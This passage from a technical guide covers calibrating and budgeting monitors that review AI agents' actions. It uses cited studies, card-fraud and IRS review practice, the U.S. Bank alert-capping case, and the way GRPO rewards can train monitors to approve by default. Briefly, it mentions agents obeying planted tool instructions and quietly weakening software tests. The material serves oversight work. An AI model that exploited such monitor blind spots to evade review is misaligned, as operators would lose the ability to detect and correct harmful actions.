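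The third option is to fix the false alarm rate at a level the operator can handle and report the detection rate there. At a false alarm rate of 1%, Monitor A detects nothing and Monitor B detects 90%. The detection rate measured this way does not depend on the base rate, but the chosen false alarm rate has to be realistic. Researchers often use 5% or 10%, which in the million-action stream would mean 50,000 or 100,000 false alarms a day.

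### High AUROC and few detections

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested how well activation probes, which read a model's internal activity, work as alarms. Gao used separate calibration data to set each threshold, aiming to keep the false alarm rate within 5% or 10% with 95% confidence, then applied the threshold unchanged to test data. The first two rows below are for monitors that combine a probe with features of the text, and the last two are for probes alone.

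| What the monitor predicts | AUROC | Detection rate, 5% budget | Detection rate, 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| The input is high-stakes | 0.957 | 64% | 74% |
| The model will refuse a request | 0.935 | 72% | 78% |
| An agent will obey a planted instruction | 0.922 | 0% | 11% |
| An agent will fail a web task | 0.874 | No threshold | No threshold |

The third row comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which text returned by a tool contains instructions from an attacker. Gao ran a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, ten times on each case. At the 5% budget, the probe detected none of the 38 cases in which the model obeyed the attacker at least once. This result contrasts with the AUROC partly because the AUROC ranks single attempts, while the detection rate is per case. The sample is also small, two cases short of the minimum Gao set in advance.

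The choice of unit also matters in practice. If a monitor has a 5% false alarm rate per step and the steps are independent, a harmless ten-step task has a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of at least one false alarm. At the 0.4% rate of auto mode's full pipeline, a harmless session of 100 actions would have a 33% chance of an interruption. An operator who wants to limit interrupted sessions therefore has to set the threshold using each session's highest score.

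The fourth row has no detection rates because there was too little data to set a threshold. Showing with 95% confidence that a threshold keeps false alarms below 5% requires at least 59 independent harmless cases, and a 10% limit requires 29, but Gao had 23. These minimums follow from the same reasoning as the rule of three. Without a valid threshold, the monitor raised no alarms. This could be mistaken for a perfect false alarm rate, but Gao recorded it as an abstention.

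Another probe on AgentDojo stayed within the 10% limit on false alarms in the calibration data but raised them in 18.7% of harmless test cases. If both sets had come from the same distribution, the chance of so many false alarms would have been about 0.2%, so the test cases probably differed in kind from the calibration cases. A threshold can become wrong after the operator sets it if agents take on different work.

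Choosing a monitor by AUROC can mean choosing the worse one. When Gao trained the refusal monitor specifically for low false alarm rates, its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% budget its detection rate rose from 78% to 81% and its false alarm rate fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. The result is exploratory because Gao found it after seeing the test data, and a similar attempt at the 5% budget lowered detection from 72% to 57%.

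Adding a probe to the text features still raised detection of high-stakes inputs from 38% to 64% at the 5% budget. But no monitor in the study reached the 80% detection rate that Gao had required at both budgets.

### How coarse scores can silence a monitor

In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that warns when an agent is about to fail its task. Its main part is a small recurrent neural network that updates a risk score after every step. They trained and tested it on recorded runs from four agent benchmarks. Failure is common in these benchmarks (about a third of runs in one and more than two thirds in the others), so the results are useful for setting thresholds but don't show how well the monitor finds rare harm.

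Huang and colleagues took the highest score in each successful calibration run and set the threshold so that about 10% of these scores would exceed it. The main network then warned of 56% to 93% of failures, depending on the benchmark. Its actual false alarm rate on new runs ranged from about 7% to 13%.

They compared it with a finite automaton, a simpler kind of model that moves between a limited number of states and gives each state one risk score. They trained 48 automata directly on the data, with limits of 8 to 64 states. At the same 10% budget, 25 of the 48 raised no alert on any test run, including all 12 on the web-browsing benchmark WebArena.

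The cause was the small number of distinct scores. Huang and colleagues examined this in another set of automata, derived from the main network, that also raised no alerts on WebArena. The budget allowed at most 12 of the 136 successful calibration runs to exceed the threshold. But in each automaton, between 15 and 62 successful runs reached the highest-risk state, so any threshold low enough for that state to raise an alert would have exceeded the budget. The procedure therefore set the threshold just above the highest score, where no run could reach it. The main network avoided this because nearly every run had a different highest score, so a suitable threshold was almost always available.

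These monitors never raised an alert, but they ranked risks fairly well. On WebArena, the 12 that Huang and colleagues trained directly had an average area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) of 0.78 to 0.80, on a task where guessing would give 0.30. A monitor can therefore have a good AUPRC or AUROC without ever raising an alert. A rounding error also hid some of the problem at first. The computer stored the threshold with too little precision to keep it above the highest score, so tied scores counted as alerts and inflated both the detection and false alarm rates.

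Finer scores mostly solved the problem. On a benchmark called SkillsBench, Huang and colleagues increased the number of states in the derived automata from about 9–14 to 80–167. The number of silent automata fell from 13 of 24 to one, although the AUPRC changed by less than 0.03.

The same thing can happen to any monitor with coarse scores, including a language model that rates actions from 1 to 10. Suppose the operator can accept false alarms on 0.4% of harmless actions, but the model gives its top rating to 0.5% of them. A strict threshold rule would switch off every alarm. The operator could instead use a second, finer score to rank the actions that share the top rating, and raise alarms on the most suspicious ones until false alarms reach the 0.4% limit.

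### Limiting misses instead of false alarms

A false alarm budget doesn't limit missed harmful actions, and a monitor that approves everything always stays within it. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) shows how to limit the miss rate instead.

In this simple monitor, a separate model, the verifier, scores the output as a language model produces it, and the monitor raises an alarm as soon as the score crosses a fixed threshold. Schirmer and colleagues first used it to limit false alarms, testing it on answers to mathematics problems, with limits from 5% upwards, and on two sets of harmful conversations and responses. The false alarm rate stayed within the chosen limits. On the mathematics problems, the monitor flagged wrong answers about halfway through, earlier than more complicated methods did.

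The share of unsafe outputs it caught depended heavily on the verifier. It was close to 100% with a verifier trained for the dataset, but stayed below 80% with a general safety classifier on conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful answers. Using the generating model's own confidence in its words instead of a verifier takes very little computation, but on mathematics problems, at a false alarm limit of about 30%, it cut detection from over 90% to around 50%.

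To limit misses, the developer calibrates on harmful examples. In the basic version of the method, a threshold at which the monitor misses *k* of *n* examples is acceptable if (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1) is at most the target miss rate. With 99 examples and a target of 5%, the monitor may miss up to four. With the same target and fewer than 19 examples, no threshold is acceptable. Among the acceptable thresholds, the developer picks the one that raises the fewest alarms. This keeps the miss rate within the target on average over possible calibration sets. A stricter version keeps the miss rate within the target with a chosen level of confidence, but typically needs more examples.

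Schirmer and colleagues tested this version on the mathematics problems. The miss rate stayed within its limit, but at low limits the false alarm rate was high. The example monitor shows how steep the price can be when harm is rare:

| Limit on the miss rate | False alarms per million actions |
|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 |
| 5% | 25,000 |
| 1% | 101,000 |

A miss limit makes a failing monitor hard to ignore, because a loss of sensitivity then produces more false alarms. Holding false alarms constant hides that loss, as in the earlier example. Reviewers facing the extra alarms may press the operator to relax the miss limit, but someone has to make that decision openly.

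The guarantee on the miss rate depends on future harmful actions resembling those in the calibration set, so it no longer holds if the kind of harm changes. A change in the base rate alone does not affect it, because the miss rate is measured only on harmful actions.

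## Deciding how many alerts people will review

The cost-based threshold in the earlier example raises an alarm whenever the probability of harm exceeds 0.1%, which produces about 7,400 alarms a day that people have to read. The alert budget is the number of actions an operator can send for review in a given period. It depends on how many reviewers there are and how long each case takes.

### From reviewers to a budget

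Suppose an operator has 20 reviewers who each spend five hours a day on alerts (alarms that go to a person), and each alert takes six minutes. Each reviewer can handle 50 alerts a day, so the team can handle 1,000, or 0.1% of the million actions. Reviewing all 7,400 alarms would take 148 reviewers. Confirmed harm probably takes longer to deal with than a false alarm, so the team may get through fewer alerts on days with more harmful actions.

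Without a budget, reviewers face a queue they can't finish. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the example monitor raises 10,089 alarms a day, 90 of them correct. If the 20 reviewers read 1,000 of these at random, they will find about 9 harmful actions, compared with about 69 if they read the 1,000 actions with the highest scores. The queue grows by about 9,000 alerts a day, so if reviewers work through it in order of arrival, an alert that arrives at the end of the first week waits about two months.

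### A fixed threshold or the top k

An operator can keep to the budget by setting a fixed threshold that produces about 1,000 alerts on a typical day. It can also rank each day's actions by score and send reviewers the top *k*, here the top 1,000. The next table compares the two rules for the example monitor, with a *d′* of 3.6.

| Harmful actions that day | Alerts, fixed threshold | Harmful actions among them | Alerts, top 1,000 | Harmful actions among them |
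|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (quiet day) | 938 | 7 | 1,000 | 7 |
| 100 (usual day) | 1,000 | 69 | 1,000 | 69 |
| 1,000 (ten times the usual harm) | 1,617 | 687 | 1,000 | 598 |

On the quiet day the rules perform equally well, although reviewers do 62 more reviews under the top-*k* rule and find almost nothing in them. On the bad day the fixed threshold produces 617 more alerts than the reviewers can read. If they start with the highest scores, they find the same 598 harmful actions as under the top-*k* rule, and another 89 harmful actions wait in the queue. If they read in random order, they find only about 425 that day.

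The fixed threshold is therefore better only if someone later reviews the alerts left in the queue. A team just large enough for a usual day has no spare capacity on usual days, and would need about ten quiet days to clear the backlog. The top-*k* rule leaves no backlog because the monitor approves everything below rank 1,000. This raises the effective threshold on the day when harm is most common, and the miss rate goes from 31% to 40%.

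The operator can't detect this from the number of alerts, which is always 1,000. The last alert on the list is more informative, because its probability of harm is about 1% on the usual day and about 21% on the bad day. At the earlier costs of $10 for a false alarm and $10,000 for a missed harmful action, on the bad day approving the next action on the list would have an expected cost of about $2,100. A monitor calibrated on usual days would put the probability at only 2.6%, so the operator has to estimate the real figure from the share of alerts near the bottom of the list that reviewers confirm as harmful. If that share jumps, the operator needs more reviewers.

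Top-*k* review also needs the full day's scores before it can rank them. It works for reviewing actions that have already run, but a monitor that has to approve or block each action before it runs needs a threshold.

### A hundred cards a day

Card-fraud investigators have long been limited to reviewing a fixed number of alerts. In *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017) modelled a system on the one their industrial partner uses. They had two sets of online payments by European cardholders, one of 21.8 million payments over 136 days, 0.19% of them fraudulent, and one of 54.8 million over 296 days, 0.24% of them fraudulent. Fraud in these data is about 20 times as common as harm in the million-action example. The two sets average about 160,000 and 185,000 payments a day, and investigators can check 100 cards a day.

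Automatic rules first block payments that are clearly fraudulent. A classifier then scores the payments that went through, and investigators phone the holders of the most suspicious cards. The cardholders' answers, which Dal Pozzolo and colleagues call feedback, are the only labels the company gets quickly. For all other payments, the company waits for cardholders to report fraud and counts a payment as genuine if nobody disputes it within a certain time.

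The two kinds of label differ a great deal. Feedback is recent and scarce, and covers mostly suspicious payments. The delayed labels are plentiful but old, and nearly all of them are for genuine payments. If a developer pools everything in one training set, the delayed labels swamp the feedback. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues instead trained one classifier on 15 days of feedback and another on eight days of delayed labels, which were at least a week old. They then averaged the two probabilities. These are the results on the larger dataset:

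| Labels used for training | Precision, payments | Precision, cards | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed labels only | 57% | 25% | 0.94 |
| Both kinds, pooled in one classifier | 61% | 25% | 0.91 |
| Feedback only | 73% | 32% | 0.87 |
| Both kinds, in two classifiers | 77% | 37% | 0.94 |
| Every recent payment, labelled at once | 63% | 30% | 0.96 |

Precision is lower for cards because one stolen card often accounts for several fraudulent payments. Using two classifiers instead of pooling let investigators find 37 stolen cards a day rather than 25 with the same number of checks. On the smaller dataset, the number rose from 22 to 35.

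The last row is an ideal that no company could achieve, because investigators would have to label every payment immediately. It has the best AUROC but finds fewer stolen cards than the two classifiers do. Training on all payments helps a classifier rank the whole stream, but at the top of the list it needs to separate fraud from genuine payments that look suspicious, which it learns from feedback.

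Precision also rose and fell with the amount of fraud. It peaked in February 2015, the month with the most fraudulent cards, and was low in October 2014, when there were the fewest. The table of quiet and bad days has the same pattern. An operator whose top-*k* precision drops should therefore check whether harm has become rarer before concluding that the monitor has gotten worse.

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues consider precision probably the most meaningful measure for such a system, because investigators can check few alerts and may start ignoring them if too many are false. But precision at the top of the list says nothing about fraud further down. At 77% precision, a list of 100 payments contains 77 of the roughly 440 fraudulent payments on an average day. (Investigators also block the cards they confirm as stolen, which prevents later fraud.)

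In a test on the smaller dataset, the two classifiers found 40% of the stolen cards that a perfect ranking would have found with a budget of 100 checks a day. They found 48% with 300 checks, even though a perfect ranking would also find more cards with that budget. The additional checks also produced more feedback for training.

### How missed harm enters the records as harmless

Cardholders catch some wrong labels in fraud detection because they read their statements and dispute payments they didn't make. Often nobody checks an AI agent's actions this way. If an agent quietly weakens a software test and the monitor approves the change, the records may permanently list it as harmless. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the operator learns the true status only of the cases the system selected for review.

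Suppose a monitor can sort the day's million actions into three groups:

| Group | Actions | Harmful actions | True rate of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very suspicious | 500 | 40 | 8% |
| Mildly suspicious | 1,000 | 30 | 3% |
| Ordinary | 998,500 | 30 | 0.003% |

The operator has a budget of 1,000 reviews and sets the monitor to flag every group with a recorded harm rate above 2%.

In the first round, the monitor correctly flags the first two groups, producing 1,500 alerts. Reviewers read all 500 very suspicious actions and half of the mildly suspicious ones, and find 40 harmful actions in the first group and 15 in the second, for a total of 55. The operator records everything else as harmless, including the 500 alerts that nobody read. The records therefore contain 15 harmful actions among 1,000 mildly suspicious ones, a rate of 1.5%, which is half the true rate and below the threshold.

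In the second round the monitor, updated on these records, flags only the very suspicious group, and reviewers find 40 harmful actions. The recorded rate for the mildly suspicious group falls to zero, so the monitor will not flag that group after later updates either. The estimated base rate has fallen from 55 to 40 in a million, although the true rate was 100 in a million in both rounds.

The figures a manager is likely to see have all improved. The backlog is gone, precision has risen from 5.5% to 8%, and recorded harm has fallen by 27%. But the detection rate has dropped from 55% to 40%. Since reviewers now use only half their time, the manager might reduce the team. If the smaller team can read fewer than 125 alerts a day, the recorded rate in the very suspicious group will also fall below 2%, and the monitor will approve everything after its next update.

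Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, proved that retraining a model only on selected cases, as in this loop, can leave it as far from the correct one as its parameters allow, even if the population never changes. Their proof uses an abstract example that also fits a monitor. In this example, every action is harmful, and the first of two types makes up 10% of the stream and the second 90%. The model has one adjustable number, which cannot be negative. Raising it makes the first type look more harmful and the second type less harmful.

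When every action is labeled, the best value is zero, where the model considers both types equally likely to be harmful. At any value above zero, the model flags only the first type. All the flagged actions turn out to be harmful, so retraining pushes the value to its maximum. If that maximum is large, the model becomes almost certain that the second type is harmless, even though that type accounts for 90% of the harm. The example shows that this can happen but not how often, because real monitors are far more flexible than this model.

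Valdrighi and colleagues also propose a remedy in which the developer sets a range for the probability of harm in each unlabeled case and trains the model against the worst-case value in that range, instead of assuming that the case is harmless. This keeps each retrained model within a bounded distance of the one that complete labels would have produced, and the bound tightens as more cases get labels. In simulated lending decisions, the method performed almost as well as training with all the labels.

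*Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) describes the opposite error, in which fraud systems record false alarms as fraud because nobody verifies the cases that the model flags. A monitor that blocks actions automatically could make both errors. If nobody checks its decisions, every blocked action counts as harmful and every approved action as harmless, so its measured accuracy is 100%.

A standard statistical correction did not solve the problem in card fraud. The correction gives more weight in training to the kinds of case that the selection process under-represents. When Dal Pozzolo and colleagues applied it to the classifier trained on feedback, precision for payments fell from 73% to 68% on the larger dataset and from 73% to 59% on the smaller one. They think this happened because the correction gives the least weight to the payments most likely to be fraudulent. It also can't supply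 labels for a group that nobody has reviewed.

### Breaking the loop with random reviews

To break the loop, reviewers have to label some actions that the monitor did not flag. In the second round of the example, they could spend 100 reviews on a random sample of the mildly suspicious group. They would expect to find three harmful actions, an estimated rate of 3%, and the monitor would start flagging the group again. On about one day in 20, such a sample would contain no harmful actions, so the operator should pool several days of samples before changing anything.

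The same 100 reviews would have less than a 1% chance of finding any harmful action if they were spread over all unflagged actions, so most of them should go to actions just below the threshold. Reviewers will probably miss the 30 harmful actions in the ordinary group either way, which is one reason to also use planted test cases.

The operator should also record unread alerts as unreviewed instead of harmless. In the first round, reviewers found 15 harmful actions among the 500 mildly suspicious ones they read, which gives the correct rate of 3% for that group. This works only if they choose at random which of the group's alerts to read. If they start with the most suspicious, the estimate will be too high.

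The US tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), has long combined random and targeted audits. Each year it audits roughly 15,000 randomly chosen tax returns, in addition to those it selects for their risk. It uses the random audits to estimate how much tax goes unpaid and to train one of its main risk scores. It leaves the targeted audits out of both calculations, which protects them from selective labels.

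Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, worked with the IRS to test whether one programme could do both jobs. They simulated 600 audits a year on data from 2006 to 2014:

| How the simulation chose returns | Unreported tax found | Error in the estimated average |
|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted amounts only | $43.6 million | 16.4% |
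| 10% at random, the rest by prediction | $41.3 million | 6.1% |
| All at random | $12.7 million | 1.5% |

Making a tenth of the audits random cut the error by more than half. It also reduced the tax found by about 5%, though the true reduction may be smaller because the confidence intervals for the two amounts overlap. Henderson and colleagues also tested a method that selects riskier returns with higher, known probabilities and then corrects for those probabilities. This method found $41.5 million with an average error of 0.4%, but individual estimates varied much more.

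Unreported tax is common, however. Almost half of the random audits in the simulation led to an adjustment of at least $200, so 60 random audits a year provide plenty of information. If only one action in 10,000 were harmful, 60 random reviews would almost certainly find nothing. The result supports reserving part of the budget for random reviews, but the 10% share does not apply when harm is rare.

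Evidence from card fraud is less favourable to random review. In *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues (2018) replayed 60 days of payments, about 200,000 a day, with a limit of 100 checks. When they used five of the checks on random payments, precision among the top 100 was significantly lower than when they checked only the payments with the highest scores. Labelling 1,000 random payments a day as genuine, without checking them, raised precision by 5.84%. About 0.2% of payments were fraudulent, so around two of these labels would have been wrong each day.

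This shortcut relies on the same assumption that drives the loop, but it helped because it gave the classifier examples of ordinary payments. The experiment was also better able to measure the drawbacks of random checks than their benefits. Carcillo and colleagues took the results of checks from existing records, so a random check could never uncover a fraud the records had missed. An operator worried about missed harm would check at random mainly to find such cases.

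Reviewers may also resist random reviews. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues expected investigators to ignore requests to check payments that were probably genuine, because each check would take time away from a high-risk case. An operator could avoid this by setting aside separate hours or staff for random reviews.

### The U.S. Bank case

Banks have to monitor transactions for signs of money laundering and report suspicious activity to the government. U.S. Bank was penalised in 2018 for limiting the number of alerts to match its staffing. The *Statement of Facts* of the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, which the bank's parent company accepted as accurate, describes how the limits worked.

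Every month, the bank's software scored transactions by how unusual they were for the customer. On the vendor's advice, the bank set it to produce a fixed number of alerts, which amounts to top-*k* review. As the bank grew, it reduced this number from 1,500 a month in 2004 to 500 by 2009. In internal memos, it usually explained the cuts as freeing investigators for a second tool, a set of 22 rules that were more likely to find suspicious activity. But the bank also capped alerts from the six rules that produced the most. As early as 2005, it acknowledged in internal documents that staffing increasingly determined the limits. For much of the period, it had only 25 to 30 investigators.

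An account that had triggered an alert from one of the rules also could not trigger another for 90 days, however suspicious its activity, according to the *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) by FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes bureau. A limited review of three rules in 2013 found that this restriction had suppressed about 6,888 alerts worth investigating.

From at least 2007, the bank tested its limits by having investigators review a sample of cases just below them. In 2009 they had reviewed 47 such cases by October, and 17 of them (36%) led to a report. In November 2011 the employee in charge of the tests wrote that the rate over the past year had averaged between 30% and 80% for the four rules tested. A report records suspicion, not proven crime, so these figures are not strictly precision. But if a third or more of the cases just below a limit deserve a report, the limit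 is far too strict.

Staff who saw the results wanted to lower the thresholds, but the bank did not have enough investigators for the additional alerts. In April 2012 it stopped the tests instead. According to the minutes, most of the suspicious customers would eventually rise above the threshold anyway. In the small sample behind this claim, fewer than half had done so. The U.S. Attorney's Office says the bank stopped the tests mainly because they kept finding high rates of suspicious activity that the bank was not addressing.

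A new compliance officer ordered the bank to drop the scoring tool's monthly alert limit. In February 2013 the bank replaced the limit with a fixed score threshold, chosen to produce about 500 alerts a month as before. The monthly number then ranged from 380 to 610. Switching from top-*k* review to a threshold made little difference because the bank based the threshold on the old quota rather than on risk.

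Removing the limits without hiring more people would not have been enough either. In June 2013, more than 57,000 customers (possibly including duplicates) triggered alerts for wire transfers, and investigators reviewed fewer than 100 of them.

The bank's regulator had repeatedly warned against fitting the monitoring to the size of the staff, and bank officials hid the practice from the regulator. After the regulator discovered the limits in 2014, a consultant examined 68 accounts that had fallen below them and found no reasonable explanation for the activity in 26. The bank later re-examined several six-month periods, which produced 24,179 new alerts and 2,121 late reports, covering $719 million in transactions. FinCEN attributes 1,528 of the late reports to suppressed alerts. Only about 9% of the new alerts led to a report, a far smaller share than in the earlier tests. The two sets of cases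 differ in other ways, but a sample taken just below a limit is likely to overstate how much harm lies further down.

The parent company agreed to pay $528 million to settle criminal charges, which prosecutors deferred for two years. FinCEN set its own penalty at $185 million but required only $70 million on top of the criminal settlement. MPR News, in *U.S. Bank fined $613M for charges relating to money laundering protections* (2018), put the total for all agencies at $613 million. The bank's offences included its limits on alerts, its failure to monitor money transfers by people who were not its customers, and its failure to report a client who ran an illegal lending business. By the time of the settlement, the bank had spent more than $200 million on improvements and employed 228 people whose work included investigating alerts.

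Operators of AI monitors do not have the same legal duty to report as the bank, and they cannot avoid some limit on reviews, but they can copy the bank's test and act on the results. When harm is rare, they will need a larger sample than 47 cases. On a usual day in the million-action example, about 1% of the actions just below the cut-off are harmful, so reviewers would have to read about 300 to find three harmful ones. By the earlier cost estimates, even a 1% rate is ten times the rate that would justify a review, so the operator should hire more reviewers.

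## Training a monitor without rewarding approval

Reviewers' decisions become training data for the next version of the monitor. Even if every label is correct, training can produce a monitor that approves by default, because harmful actions are so rare that approving everything already gets an almost perfect average score.

### What a monitor learns first

Developers usually train a classifier to minimise its average loss over all examples. With the standard log loss, the loss is −ln *s* for a harmful action with score *s* and −ln(1 − *s*) for a harmless one. An untrained monitor that scores every action 0.5 has an average loss of 0.693. If it instead scores every action 0.0001, the base rate in the million-action example, its loss falls to about 0.001. This is a 99.85% reduction, but the monitor hasn't learned to tell harmful actions from harmless ones. A developer who looks only at the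 loss might think training was nearly finished.

Scores fall first because of the gradient, which determines how each training step changes the model. Each example moves the log odds of the score in proportion to the gap between the score and the label (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless). At a score of 0.5, a harmless action pushes scores down as strongly as a harmful one pushes them up, but there are 9,999 times as many harmless actions. The two effects balance only when the average score has fallen to the base rate, the fraction of actions that are harmful. The monitor can still learn to tell harmful actions from harmless ones after that, but it has very few harmful examples to learn from.

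Developers compute each training step from a small batch of examples, and a random batch of 1,024 actions has a 90% chance (0.9999¹⁰²⁴) of containing no harmful action. Every example in such a batch pushes scores down. In one pass through a million actions, only about 95 of the 977 batches contain a harmful action.

### When identical answers give no signal

Developers often train language-model monitors further with reinforcement learning, in which the model receives a reward for each answer. In a common method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model answers the same case several times. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. If all the answers receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the case, even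 if all the answers are wrong.

Suppose a monitor has a 1% chance of blocking any action and answers each case eight times. It approves 92% of harmful actions all eight times, so only about eight of the day's 100 harmful actions provide any training signal. About 77,000 harmless actions receive at least one block, and training on each of those sets of eight answers makes approval more likely.

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text*, observed such a collapse when they trained a small language model to predict which hospital patients would be readmitted. The true readmission rate was 22%, but one version predicted readmission for only 6% of patients. Its training skipped cases where all the answers earned the same reward, but did not balance the two classes. Its macro-F1, which averages a combined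 measure of precision and recall across the classes, was 0.586, compared with 0.620 before reinforcement learning. Macro-F1 rose to 0.652 when Zhou and colleagues also filled each batch with equal numbers of cases from both classes.

Imbalance alone does not always cause a collapse. On a task about legal contracts, where the rarest of three classes made up 11% of cases, the unbalanced version scored slightly higher than the balanced one. The model was far more accurate on contracts than on readmissions, and a model that can't tell the classes apart gains more by guessing the most common one.

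Skipping uninformative cases can greatly reduce the compute needed for training. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a team at Meta trained a model on only the 61 of 677 examples where its repeated answers disagreed, and it did about as well as when trained on all of them. But for a monitor that already leans toward approval, the skipped cases include the harmful actions it approves every time. Reinforcement learning can't correct these errors because the monitor never produces a block to reward, so the developer should first use these cases for supervised training, where the model learns directly from the right answer.

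### When approval pays

The reward itself can also favour approval. Suppose a monitor earns *B* points for a correct block, loses *F* for a wrong block and loses *M* for a miss. It also earns a speed bonus of *S* whenever it approves an action, because the agent can continue without delay. If the probability of harm is *p*, the expected rewards are:

approve: *S* − *pM*

block: *pB* − (1 − *p*)*F*

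Approval therefore pays when:

*p* < (*F* + *S*) / (*F* + *M* + *B*)

Without the speed bonus and the points for a correct block, this is the cost-based threshold from the section on calibration. The next table uses the same cost ratio as before (*F* = 1, *M* = 1,000, *B* = 0) and the example monitor with a *d′* of 3.6.

| Speed bonus *S* | Approval pays below | Harmful actions missed | False alarms |
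|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 12 | 7,300 |
| 1 | 0.2% | 17 | 4,200 |
| 9 | 1% | 30 | 1,000 |
| 99 | 10% | 56 | 90 |

A bonus as large as the penalty for a wrong block doubles the threshold. If the bonus exceeds *M* + *B*, the monitor gets a higher reward for approving than for blocking, even when the action is certain to be harmful.

Using small round numbers for the rewards can cause more misses than adding a speed bonus. If a monitor gets 1 point for a correct block, −1 for a wrong block and −2 for a miss, approving has the higher expected reward whenever the probability of harm is below 25%, even without a speed bonus. The example monitor would then miss 67 of the 100 harmful actions. A speed bonus of 1 point would raise the threshold to 50% and the misses to 78.

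All of this is a derivation that assumes training finds the best policy for the reward. None of the experiments described below tested it by varying a bonus for speed.

### How GRPO can cancel the penalty for a miss

A developer might respond by raising the penalty for a miss, but standard GRPO can cancel the change. *AdsWorldEngine* (Zuo, Xu et al., 2026) demonstrates this for a model at Microsoft that judges whether to show an advertisement in a chatbot conversation. The model's reward was 1 for a correct decision, −1 for a missed opportunity and −2 for an unwelcome advertisement.

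Suppose *k* of *G* answers earn a higher reward *H* and the rest earn a lower reward *L*. After division by the standard deviation, the advantages are:

better answers: √((*G* − *k*)/*k*)

worse answers: −√(*k*/(*G* − *k*))

Neither expression contains *H* or *L*. If one of eight answers blocks a harmful action, that answer's advantage is √7, or about 2.6, whether the penalty for a miss is 1 point or 1,000.

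This matters a great deal for a monitor that can only approve or block. Among actions that look alike to it, each harmful one shifts the monitor toward blocking as much as each harmless one shifts it toward approval. Training therefore favours approval whenever fewer than half of these actions are harmful, whatever penalties the developer chose. This is the same as using the 0.5 cut-off, at which the example monitor misses 78 of 100 harmful actions.

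Zuo and colleagues solve this by leaving out the division, which makes the advantages proportional to *H* − *L*. Compared with a prompted GPT-5, their supervised model showed 75% fewer unwelcome advertisements but also 17% fewer welcome ones. After training with the modified GRPO, it showed as many welcome ones as GPT-5 and 39% fewer unwelcome ones. This stage made the model more willing to show advertisements, even though the reward penalized an unwelcome one twice as heavily as a missed opportunity. Supervised training had apparently made it more cautious than the reward called for. Although the algebra is certain, they did not report a run with the division left in, so the practical benefit of removing it is uncertain.

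A speed bonus that depends on response time causes a different problem. If all eight answers approve a harmful action, they would normally provide no signal. With the bonus, their rewards differ slightly, and the division scales those differences up to full size, so the case trains the monitor to approve faster.

A monitor that reasons less may also miss more harmful actions. When Liu and colleagues rewarded only correct verdicts, their model's explanations shrank from roughly 250 words to fewer than 50, even though they gave no bonus for speed. Adding a reward for reasoning of a certain length raised the detection rate from 49% to 67% in one model and from 58% to 61% in another, while precision fell by one or two percentage points. The confidence intervals overlap in both cases, so this is only suggestive evidence that rewarding speed would increase misses.

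Unequal rewards for explanations can shift verdicts too. *SEVA* (2026) describes a model that checks whether a source supports a claim. Rejecting a claim could earn the model rewards for both naming the type of error and proposing a fix, while accepting one earned a single reward. After training with GRPO, the model rejected too many claims, with 35.9% false positives on one benchmark. A monitor that earns extra points for a well-argued approval could instead become biased toward approving. *SEVA* suggests normalising rewards separately for each true label, but does not test this.

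### An experiment with a triage model

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) is the closest test of these ideas in a language-model monitor. Canale simulated a large company's computer systems under attack and trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to decide which security alerts to close and which to pass on to analysts. Before training, the model closed 84% of the alerts about real attacks and 99% of the false alarms, so it was already close to approving everything by default.

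The reward gave 1 point for closing a false alarm and 0 for sending it to review. For a real attack, it gave −1 point for closing the alert and 0.5 for sending it to review. If an alert has probability *p* of being an attack, the expected reward is 1 − 2*p* for closing it and 0.5*p* for sending it to review, so closing it earns more when *p* is below 40%. With that threshold, the example monitor would miss 74 of 100 harmful actions in the million-action stream.

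Canale first used supervised training without certain types of attack, then ran GRPO six times with different settings. The table gives the share of alerts that each version closed.

| Training | Familiar attacks | New types of attack | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, one pass through the data | 11% | 36% | 89% |
| Supervised, two passes | 2% | 13% | 89% |
| One pass, then GRPO (six runs) | 14–34% | 43–86% | 94–99% |

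Every GRPO run made the model close more alerts of all three kinds. In signal detection terms, sensitivity to familiar attacks stayed about the same or rose slightly (from 2.5 to between 2.5 and 2.9), while the criterion rose from 0 to between 0.3 and 0.9. The model could still distinguish attacks from false alarms, but it required more evidence before passing an alert on. The second supervised pass raised sensitivity to 3.2 and lowered the criterion.

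These results fit the idea that the model learned when closing is worth the risk, but Canale considers this a hypothesis. Raising the penalty for closing an attack from 1 to 5 lowered the 40% threshold to 15%. On new types of attack, closures fell from 57% to 43% in one pair of runs but rose from 68% to 70% in the other. The cancellation described above partly explains this mixed effect, because the larger penalty made a difference only in groups with at least three different rewards. In addition, only 18 to 39 of the 320 groups in each run gave any training signal.

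In another configuration, the supervised model had seen all types of attack and closed 27% of attacks, which GRPO reduced to 16%. Canale suggests that GRPO may pull a model toward the operating point its reward favours, whether the model starts above or below it. The advertisement result above is consistent with this. Because attacks made up 57% of the training alerts, the experiment gives evidence about the effect of rewards but doesn't test what happens when attacks are rare.

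### Comparing the remedies

*SAGE* (2026), a paper on fraud detection, lists resampling and class weights as the common remedies for imbalance. In resampling, the developer discards harmless examples or repeats harmful ones. A class weight multiplies the loss on every harmful example, often by the ratio of harmless to harmful examples.

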